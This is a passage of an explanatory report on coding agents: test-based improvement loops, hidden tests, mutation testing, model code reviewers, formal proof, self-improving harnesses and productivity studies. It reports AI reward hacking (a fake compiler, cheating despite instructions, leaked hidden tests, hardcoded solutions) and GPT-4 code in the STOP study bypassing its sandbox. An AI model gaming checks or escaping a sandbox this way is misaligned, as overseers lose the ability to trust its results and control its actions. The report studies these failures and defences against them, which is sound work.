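| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.15 | +0.12 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 36% |

The checker's accuracy and the rate at which the agent proposes harmful changes are the same in every row. The loop starts to do damage only because the easy improvements have run out. With these numbers, the damage starts when $p$ falls below one in six.

If $p$ starts at 0.6 and falls by 10% each round, the program is at its best after 13 rounds. After 36 rounds it is worse than at the start, although the measured score may have risen the whole time. The kernel experiment fits this pattern, since real gains fell further behind the score over the rounds. Real loops could deteriorate faster than in the model, because an agent that discovers an exploit also raises $f$.

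The firm can stop the loop in time, if it can tell when to stop, or it can improve the checker. When $p$ is 0.1, the loop helps again if the checker accepts fewer than 15% of harmful changes. But a stricter checker may also reject more good changes, which lowers $s$.

### Hidden tests and monitoring

An agent can't write a table of answers to tests it has never seen, so hidden tests would have exposed the fake compiler at once. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a loop rewrite a research agent and kept only the versions that did better on hidden data. On a separate set of kernel tasks, the agent's rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%. That comparison had only 38 cases, and the researchers don't know which rewrites caused the drop. They also warn that noisy scores can cause the loop to keep a bad version, which later rounds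 then build on.

Hidden tests become less useful as a loop continues. The loop uses the hidden score to decide whether to keep each change, so after enough rounds it can select programs that happen to suit those particular tests. A final set of tests that plays no part in any decision avoids this problem, but only if people don't use it repeatedly. The tests also have to stay hidden, and GPT-5.6 Sol revealed some of METR's hidden tests.

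Another option is to show the agent more tests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden results fell from 35 points to nine for one database, but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. An agent can use more tests to find what it has missed, but they don't help much if it can't do the work.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model was very good at detecting clear cases of reward hacking, and that hidden tests added little. Their experiment made it easy for agents to cheat in ways that anyone reading the code can spot, such as editing the tests or copying the expected answers into the program. Hidden tests are probably more useful for catching unintentional errors in code that looks reasonable.

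A monitor can also check how an agent gets its result. While training a model, the Qwen Team penalized it for suspicious actions, such as looking up the original fix online. On three versions of SWE-bench, the average share of attempts that passed the tests by suspicious means fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without them rose from 40% to 61%. These figures relied on the same monitor, so passes that used tricks it couldn't detect were counted as legitimate. The team kept updating the monitor during training because the model could discover new shortcuts.

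Telling a model not to cheat does much less. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 METR test in which a model reward hacked 80% of the time, and 70% of the time when the prompt asked it not to.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Anthropic advises breaking a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail, which is a small example of mutation testing. In full mutation testing, a tool makes hundreds of faulty copies of a program, called mutants, and counts how many fail the tests.

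*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used this method to grade tests that agents had written. The agents got detailed descriptions of 165 programs, and the researchers made an average of 74 mutants of each program. Claude Opus 5 did best, but its tests caught only 55.5% of the mutants, and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%. These models were much better at writing the programs themselves from the same descriptions, and their programs passed about 92% of the reference tests.

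The weak tests often covered a feature's basic use but not unusual combinations. One program was supposed to search several files at once, and the mutant ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol's test gave it only one file, so the test passed. Combining three models' tests raised the share of mutants caught to only 59%, which suggests that the models' tests often miss the same mutants.

Agents do better on smaller jobs. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that the tests agents wrote while fixing problems in SWE-bench Verified caught 68.1% of the faults planted in the agents' own changes.

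Agents also write better tests when they are told which faults the existing tests missed. *LoLBench* (2026) reports that a set of tests caught 61% of 1,688 mutants, which are faults planted in the code on purpose. Two agents then wrote extra tests, many of them aimed at the mutants that had been missed, and the share caught rose to 96%. That figure overstates how well the tests would catch other faults, because the agents were trying to catch these same mutants. A fairer check would use new faults planted after the tests were written.

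Mutation testing is already practical for large companies. According to *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), Meta has a system in which agents plant faults, identify those that make no difference and write tests for the rest. But it can be slow. If the billing firm's tests take two minutes, running them on 500 mutants one at a time takes almost 17 hours. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original code, so no test can catch them (*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, 2026).

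A more basic limit is that mutants are variations on the existing program. If the program charges late fees that the customer's contract doesn't allow, a test that expects those fees will catch many mutants and so get a high mutation score.

### Another model as the reviewer

*The End of Code Review (2026)* argues that coding agents should completely replace mandatory human review. The best evidence for this is how quickly model reviewers are improving. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source programs that had each introduced a bug people later confirmed. In February 2026, the best model mentioned the bug in its top five comments 47.7% of the time. By July, Claude Opus 5 did so 71.9% of the time.

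Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change. Those bugs had got past the projects' own checks, so a model reviewer can add something to human review. But model reviewers did worse on large changes, and their scores fell by up to 25.5% on code from inside a large company, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. They also sometimes relied on misleading comments in the code, which is a particular risk when another model wrote the comments.

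Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) got a much less favorable result in *CR-Bench-v2*, where the best systems found about a third of known bugs. Their tests used older or smaller models, such as GPT-5.2, and a different set of bugs. One commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the bugs, so a team that judged it by its comments could easily overrate it. Pereira and colleagues recommend using such agents to assist human reviewers, not to decide what gets merged.

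A useful reviewer must accept good changes as well as catch bugs, since one that rejected every change would catch every bug. If the firm in the simple model adds a reviewer that stops 64% of the harmful changes that pass the tests, the rate $f$ falls from 25% to 9%. When $p$ is 0.1, the loop becomes worthwhile again only if the reviewer wrongly rejects fewer than about 40% of the good changes. Every change that Yang and colleagues used had a known bug, so their detection rates don't measure how often a model would block a good one.

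### What a proof can settle

Formal proof avoids the sampling problem. A person or an AI first writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. The agent then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Finally, a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step by fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent found the proof or whether anyone trusts the agent.

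The billing firm's specification might include the rule

$$\text{fee}(i) = 0.05 \times \text{amount}(i) \quad \text{for every overdue invoice } i.$$

A proof would cover every possible amount, including those that no test has tried. But suppose the firm's contracts charge the fee only on the unpaid part of a bill. A customer who has paid $150 of a $200 bill should then be charged $2.50, while the specification requires $10. The program would overcharge that customer, and the proof would still be valid, because the proof checker only compares the program with the specification. Someone still has to check the specification against the contracts.

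An agent can also exploit an incomplete specification. If the only rule is that no invoice may have two late fees, a program that never charges late fees satisfies it, and the proof is very easy. A loop that rewards finished proofs could favor that program for the same reason the other loop chose the fake compiler.

The Qwen Team points out that writing a complete specification is hard because people often don't know what they want until they see a program do something else. Existing documents are seldom enough. Egashira and colleagues found that developers' own documentation left out a lot. As a result, the tests GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from it for a sample of 30 programs caught only 4% of mutants, compared with 25.5% when it worked from the detailed descriptions.

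Proof is more promising for changes that shouldn't alter what a program does, because the old version can again serve as the standard. The specification for merging the two late-fee functions can require the new code to give the same result as the old code for every input, but the new code will then keep any mistakes in the old code.

In the simple model, a proof requirement brings $f$ close to zero for any harm that the specification rules out. It may also lower $s$, because an agent can write a good change and fail to prove it correct. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because no automatic method can decide for every program whether it meets a given requirement about its behavior. Proof is least suitable for goals with no exact definition, such as making an AI agent better at research. Srikanth and colleagues call it "generally impractical" to prove that an agent's rewrite of itself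 will be beneficial, which is why systems that rewrite themselves usually rely on tests.

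## Can a coding agent keep improving its own code?

An agent that improves its own code may do its next task better, whereas speeding up the billing firm's revenue report doesn't make the agent any better at its job. The next task could be another improvement to the agent's own code. Whether such gains can build on one another depends partly on what the agent can change.

### Harness, training software and model

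A change to the harness takes effect on the next task. Suppose the billing firm's agent keeps crashing because some commands print millions of characters, more than the model can take in. The agent can stop the crashes by rewriting its harness to pass on only part of a long output, without any change to the model.

Training software is the code that turns data and computing power into a model. An agent that improves this code makes the next model better or cheaper to train, but does not improve itself. AlphaEvolve made this kind of improvement when it cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

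Improving the model itself means changing its weights, the numbers set during training. This takes a training run, so it is slower and usually more expensive than editing a harness.

While the model stays fixed, a better harness can only do so much. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, split an agent's score into two parts. If $r$ is the share of tasks on which the agent delivers any result, and $q$ is the average quality of what it delivers, then

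$$S = r \times q.$$

Suppose an agent finishes 80 of 100 tasks and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 48. A perfect harness might let it finish all 100, but it would score only 60 unless its accuracy also improved.

A harness can improve the answers too, for example with better tools or a second check of the work. But it mostly helps a model do what it could already do. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let agents edit their own harnesses for eight programming languages and three models. The gains came from correcting avoidable mistakes and were close to zero where a model made few such mistakes.

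The limit doesn't hold if a stronger model writes the harness. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the harness of a tiny model that did simulated household chores. The final harness completed every practice task without calling the tiny model at all, because Opus had written the solutions into the code. A model that improves its own harness doesn't have a stronger model to supply solutions.

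### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early system of this kind. It starts with a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The system then gives the improver its own code to improve:

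$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L).$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after round $t$, and $L$ is the language model. The score $\hat{u}$ measures how well an improver improves other programs, by averaging the scores of the programs it produces on practice tasks.

The main practice task was to work out a hidden rule from examples, some of them wrongly labeled. With GPT-4, the original improver scored about 61%, and the average score on new examples rose over the first one to three rounds. One improved version also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. It scored 75% on a logic puzzle, compared with 21% for the original, but only 22.1%, compared with 20.6%, on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

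Weaker models made their improvers worse. Only 12% of the runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of at least 3%, and the average fell. The method also needs many model calls, because each improver is scored by running it on all the practice tasks, and each task takes several calls. GPT-4 sometimes removed restrictions. In 0.42% of 10,000 proposed improvements, the new code appeared to bypass the sandbox, and where comments mentioned this, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar.

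### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, much like AlphaEvolve's pool of programs, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants.
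2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test runs, propose a new feature and write it into a copy of its own code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on more.
4. Add it to the archive if it still works, even if it scored lower than its parent.

They ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. They then tested the best agents with other models and on the benchmark that hadn't been used to improve them.

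| Test | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The original agent had only two tools, so there was plenty to improve. Later versions could view a few lines instead of a whole file, or make several attempts and have a model pick the best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was newer than the model used during the search, but did no better with the original harness. It did much better with the improved one, so the original harness had been limiting both models.

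One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and a lot of paid model use. The resulting agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that SWE-bench's organizers had checked, but did not match the best private ones. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether more rounds would have helped.

They also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, even when its descendants had become better coders. The gains in that version tapered off quickly. This is some of the best evidence that self-improvement can compound, since it suggests that a better coding agent is also better at improving coding agents. The rules for choosing parents and managing the archive stayed fixed in both versions. A successor, *Hyperagents* (2026), lets the system edit the procedure it uses to improve itself.

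### How luck can look like progress

Loops that test many versions tend to overstate their gains. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 50%, and the loop tests 20 variants that are all exactly as good. Each one attempts 60 tasks. The standard error of a score, its typical distance from the truth, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.065,$$

or about 6.5 points. The best of 20 such scores is, on average, 1.87 standard errors too high. So the winner appears to score about 62%, a gain of 12 points from luck alone. Tian and colleagues give an upper limit for this error. With $K$ variants and a standard error of $s$, it averages at most

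$$s\sqrt{2 \ln K},$$

which is 16 points here. The example treats every task as a coin toss. Scores vary less from run to run if an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others.

A lucky score can also make a loop look stuck. If a harness with a true score of 50% happens to get 62%, and the loop records that as the score to beat, a variant that is really five points better will usually score around 55%, and the loop will reject it. Tian and colleagues avoid this by retesting the harness after every accepted change and using the new score as the next baseline.

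Repeating the same tasks can't show whether a change works only on those tasks, so the loop's operator also needs new ones. In the example, the winner's luck wouldn't carry over to 60 new tasks, and its expected score would fall back to 50%. Confirming a small real gain takes many more tasks. If each harness gets its own set of new tasks, it takes about 800 tasks per harness for a five-point difference to reach two standard errors. Giving both harnesses the same new tasks can reduce that number. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses 50 SWE-bench tasks to improve the harness and keeps the other 450 for the final test.

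The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 14% to 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its search. Its best agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, so almost a third of the gain did not carry over.

### The successors of 2026

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, ran one of the most demanding tests. Each model started with a 49-line harness and attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks. It then read the records of its attempts and rewrote the harness it was running on. After five rounds, each with new tasks, Xu scored the harness on tasks that had not appeared in any round.

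| Model | Original harness | After five rounds | Codex or Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% |

The first two gains are too large to be luck, and three separate runs with GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly the same result. A model can match a professional harness in five rounds, starting from almost nothing. Almost all of Sol's gain came from tasks that had previously crashed or run out of time, which is consistent with the formula for $S$. Over half of GLM-5.3's gain, by contrast, came from tasks it had previously answered wrongly.

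GPT-5.6 Luna damaged its own harness. In the first round it added code that deleted old messages to save space, sometimes including the user's request. Its runs got longer as it searched for the missing information. Luna treated the longer runs as pointless repetition and deleted even more, cutting the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The loop did not compare the new harness's score with the old one's, so nothing stopped these changes.

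Sol's harness also raised the average score by 12.5 points on five benchmarks that played no part in the first five rounds. Most of that gain came from one benchmark on which the original harness kept crashing. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, which could be chance. Two more rounds on a new kind of task, which included images and video, raised Sol's score on those tasks by 10 points but lowered its average on the original five benchmarks by 2.7 points, partly because a new rule made one type of task impossible.

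Xu scored only the original harness and the versions after five and seven rounds on unseen tasks, so the results don't show how much each round contributed. Tian and colleagues measured every round. With a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a travel-planning agent's score rose from 0.156 to 0.292 over 13 rounds, and almost all of the gain carried over to unseen tasks. In a second experiment, on using websites, the score rose by 0.14 over 13 rounds, but 0.12 of that came from a single change in round 10, which let the model see the last two pages instead of one. After nine rounds, it would have looked as if no further improvement was possible, so a few flat rounds are weak evidence of a limit.

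Other papers report broader success. *Self-Harness* (2026) found gains in all nine combinations of model and benchmark it tested, using small edits and a check for regressions. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) improved a harness on one benchmark and found that the improved harness also helped on another benchmark and with three other model families. *TransHarness* (2026) reports gains that carried over to new tasks even for strong models in mature harnesses, where there should be less left to fix.

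Ding and colleagues are more skeptical. They examined 21 cases in which a harness had clearly improved on its practice tasks. On average, 54% of the gain came from exploiting quirks of the benchmark and 14% from using more computing power per task. In one mathematics test, the same odd answer was correct for 21 of 35 practice questions, and all three systems they tried learned to pick it. The same flaw affected 53 of the unseen questions. One tiny model got all 53 right but only 31% of the others, so even scores on new tasks can be misleading if the tasks come from the same faulty source.

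Excluding the household chores, the gain was smaller on unseen tasks than on practice tasks in 13 of 15 cases, and in four cases the new harness was worse than the original. But many of these experiments used small models, and the results were better for software tasks than for mathematics.

The extra computing power also complicates comparisons. A harness that makes five attempts and picks the best will usually beat one that makes a single attempt, but the user could get much of that gain without two weeks of searching. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared improving the harness with simply using more computing power on each task, giving both similar total amounts. Improving the harness did no better on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, but did 80% better on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

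Training the model can remove failures that remain after the harness is improved. Tian and colleagues trained a slightly larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, on its own best attempts with the improved harness. The share of attempts at unseen tasks in which it delivered a poor plan fell from 28% to 5%, even with the original harness. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) alternates between improving the harness and training the model, so that each new harness targets the failures of a newly trained model. This loop can improve performance beyond what a fixed model allows, but it still needs a reliable way to choose which attempts to train on.

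### The case for continued gains

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors and will probably keep doing so. It cites an eightfold rise in code per engineer and a 52-fold speedup of a small training program. It also presents evidence about judgment, which many people expect to be the last obstacle.

Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed several Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It rated the answer from the best model of November 2025 as better 51% of the time, and the answer from the best model of April 2026 as better 64% of the time.

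Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had made poor choices, so this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was good, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, although the judge was also a Claude model.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the ideal. The agents closed 97% of it, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. People had also chosen the problem and how to score it.

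AI can help improve training software in many other ways, such as looking for bugs, cleaning and reordering the training data, writing faster code for the chips, and running small experiments that nobody had time for. Each kind of work may follow an S-curve, with little progress while AI is too weak to help, then a lot, then little again once it has used up the best ideas. If better models keep making new kinds of work possible, total progress can keep rising after individual curves flatten. Much of this help is recent, so models already in use were trained with little of it.

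Karpathy's loop cut training time by 11% on code that an expert had already tuned. Schmid reports in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loop ran about 700 experiments on nanochat, a small program for training a language model, and found about 20 changes that also worked on a larger model. Together, these changes reduced the time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

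### The case for diminishing returns

About 97% of those experiments produced nothing that carried over, and the next search has to start from code in which the 20 easiest faults are already fixed. The first search's result doesn't show how much later searches will save. If each later search uses the same resources but saves only half as large a percentage as the one before, training time will never fall much below 1.6 hours, however many searches follow. If each search instead saves another 11%, ten searches bring it down to 38 minutes.

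Harnesses show signs of the same problem. Within two rounds, all four of Xu's models had added ways to shorten long outputs, stop slow commands and compress old messages. These changes bring large gains, but an agent can make them only once. The two best harnesses ended up about level with Codex and Claude Code. If professional engineers have already found most of the useful changes, we would expect returns to fall at around that level.

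Anthropic accepts that its trends could level off as S-curves, perhaps because more data and computing power can't produce good research judgment, or because chips and electricity run short. It thinks this is unlikely, because "We have not yet seen that curve bend." But we can't tell from the 52-fold speedup whether improvements are getting harder to find, because every model in that test starts from the same slow code. Anthropic warns that the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speedup. Company-wide evidence is also inconclusive, since METR found signs of acceleration at Anthropic while Google reported none in October.

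### What would tell them apart

A fairer test would give an old model and a new one the same budget and have each try to speed up both last year's training code and this year's. The old model's results on the two versions would show how much harder it has become to find improvements, while the two models' results on this year's code would show how much better AI has become at finding them. Suppose the old model cuts 11% from last year's training time. If the new model can cut at least 11% from this year's, AI is improving fast enough to make up for the easy improvements having already been made. If it cuts only 4%, returns are diminishing despite the better model.

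METR (2026) proposes a related measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI at improving something. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. If this horizon kept rising with new models while the record became harder to beat, that would be evidence for continued gains. If it stopped rising, that would suggest that AI had found the cheap improvements but people were still more cost-effective at finding the expensive ones.

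Agents that edit their own harnesses need a slightly different test, in which the model stays the same. The original agent and its improved descendant would each get the same budget to improve a third agent, and the results would be compared on fresh tasks. If the descendant does better, and its own descendants win by as much or more, self-improvement is compounding. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison comes close, but it covers 80 rounds with a 2024 model and a very basic starting harness. Repeating it with a current model and Codex or Claude Code as the starting harness would be much more informative.

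## Does faster coding produce more software?

An agent that writes code ten times as fast as a person won't necessarily deliver software ten times as fast. When a billing firm changes its late-fee rules, someone still has to decide on the new rules, review the code and release it. Researchers have measured AI's effect at several stages of this process, from the time one task takes to the number of people who use the finished program, and the gains tend to be smaller at later stages.

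### Time saved on a task

The best-known trial found that AI made developers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on real tasks from their own projects. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

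Coding agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the believed and measured effects still matters, because many later figures depend on what people believe.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

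METR considers this trial's results unreliable, and probably too low, because some developers stayed away or held back tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

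Running several agents at once causes a different problem. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If both tasks take up the same hour and the developer records an hour for each, the trial counts two hours of work instead of one. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI had made their work three times as fast but had raised its value by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question. The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken days. That is a large gain in speed, but the gain in value is smaller because the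 chart wasn't worth days of work.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the overestimates in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could find public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

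Epoch AI looked at what developers produced rather than asking them. It had three AI models estimate how long each pull request in OpenAI's public Codex repository would take an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the hours for each person and day. In the second quarter of 2026, the daily total per person exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the 41 main contributors' working days.

The share had been 2% a year earlier, but that was only two of 101 days. In the second half of 2025 it was about 1%, so the recent rise doesn't depend on the unusual first figure. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. It also assigned work to the day engineers saved it, so a week's work saved all at once would look like one extraordinarily productive day.

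### From code to finished features

Even a perfect measure of time saved wouldn't show whether companies finish more work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied this using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a work-tracking program. Firms adopted AI at different times, so the study could compare how each firm's work changed after adoption with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted it.

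After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of Jira tasks and larger projects they completed rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

The comparison is fair only if early adopters would have followed the same trend as later ones without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue this is plausible because much of the difference in timing comes from how long legal and security approval takes. They also count a whole firm as an adopter even if many of its employees don't use the tools. This lowers the estimates, but it should do so for both code and completed work, so it can't easily explain the gap between the two.

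Another possibility is that firms completed the same number of tasks but each task was bigger. Chen and Stratton tested this by predicting how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average. Their result doesn't rule out a modest gain of, say, 8%, which would be worth a lot to a large company.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to track how the gain shrinks from one stage to the next. It covers three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

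| What they counted | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. (A release is a packaged version of a program for people to use.)

These are averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter. Total code activity therefore probably rose by less than 180%.

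By 2025 many developers were using AI without leaving any public trace, so Demirer and colleagues compared adopters with similar developers from a year earlier. This avoids comparing AI users with hidden ones, but anything else that changed during the year can look like an effect of AI. Developers may also try a new tool just as they start a busy period. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools that don't use AI and found very small effects.

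The figure for releases is less certain than the others. It covers only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before they adopted a tool, and most hadn't. It also counts a release with one small fix the same as one with 50 new features. If AI leads developers to put more into each release, the 30% rise understates the gain.

Data from app stores suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less sharply in Google's Play Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and a growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Most business software, such as the billing firm's program, never appears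 in an app store, so these data can't show whether it has improved.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

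AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026. It could have come from AI, such as automatic reviewers used across the company, or from something else. The researchers put AI's true effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

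Developers don't seem to have split one change into several, though a target like this encourages it, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The age of the code mattered more. After developers adopted AI, their pull requests rose by 44% in repositories that the company had created since 2022. In older repositories they rose by only 12%, an increase that could be due to chance.

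Conditions at the company were close to ideal for AI to help, since it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories. Its developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the most productive ones may simply have used it more. The data don't show whether customers got twice as many useful features, and Chen and Stratton's results are a reason to doubt it, since firms in their data merged more code without clearly completing more work.

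### The review bottleneck

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, explains why a large speedup in coding can have a small effect on delivery. If coding takes a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If coding is 30% of delivery time and becomes ten times as fast, then

$$S = \frac{1}{0.7 + 0.03} \approx 1.37.$$

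If coding takes 30% of developers' working time, even instant coding would make development only 1.43 times as fast. The 30% is an example, but it is close to the 24% that developers reported in the survey Forrester cited.

Suppose a new feature takes the billing firm 100 hours: 30 to decide what to build and design it, 30 to code it, 25 to review and test it, and 15 to release it.

| What changes | Total hours | Speedup |
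|---|---|---|
| Coding becomes 10 times as fast | 73 | 1.37 |
| Coding becomes 10 times as fast, but review takes 50% longer | 85.5 | 1.17 |
| Coding becomes 10 times as fast and review twice as fast | 60.5 | 1.65 |
| Coding and review both become 10 times as fast | 50.5 | 1.98 |
| Coding and review both take no time | 45 | 2.22 |

Once coding takes three hours, making it instant saves at most three more hours, while halving review time saves 12.5 hours. If AI also automates review, delivery becomes about twice as fast. To go much beyond that, the firm would have to speed up its decisions, design work and releases too.

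Amdahl's law describes one feature going through each stage in turn, but a team that works on many changes at once can also build up a queue. If the billing firm's reviewers can handle 12 changes a week and its programmers write 20 with the help of agents, the queue grows by eight changes a week. After ten weeks, 80 changes are waiting, which is nearly seven weeks of reviewing. Faster coding only makes the queue longer until the firm reviews faster, adds reviewers or reviews less.

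Demirer and colleagues estimate how tightly each stage depends on human effort. They express this as an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, and get 0.25, where zero would mean that it can't replace it at all. For illustration, give code ($X$) and human effort at the next stage ($H$) equal weight, and start both at 1. Output is then

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

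In the study *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. Beyond that, more code makes almost no difference. A 2026 blog post about the study, with the same title, notes that this closely resembles Amdahl's law.

The company that doubled its pull requests ran into this problem. Because it also had more developers, its total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that those labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

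The company kept up mostly by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also looked less closely, and the share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Review didn't stop the company from merging twice as much per developer, but people did a smaller share of it. Whether that was a good trade depends on how good the AI reviewers are, and even the best model in the tests by Yang, He and colleagues missed more than a quarter of known bugs.

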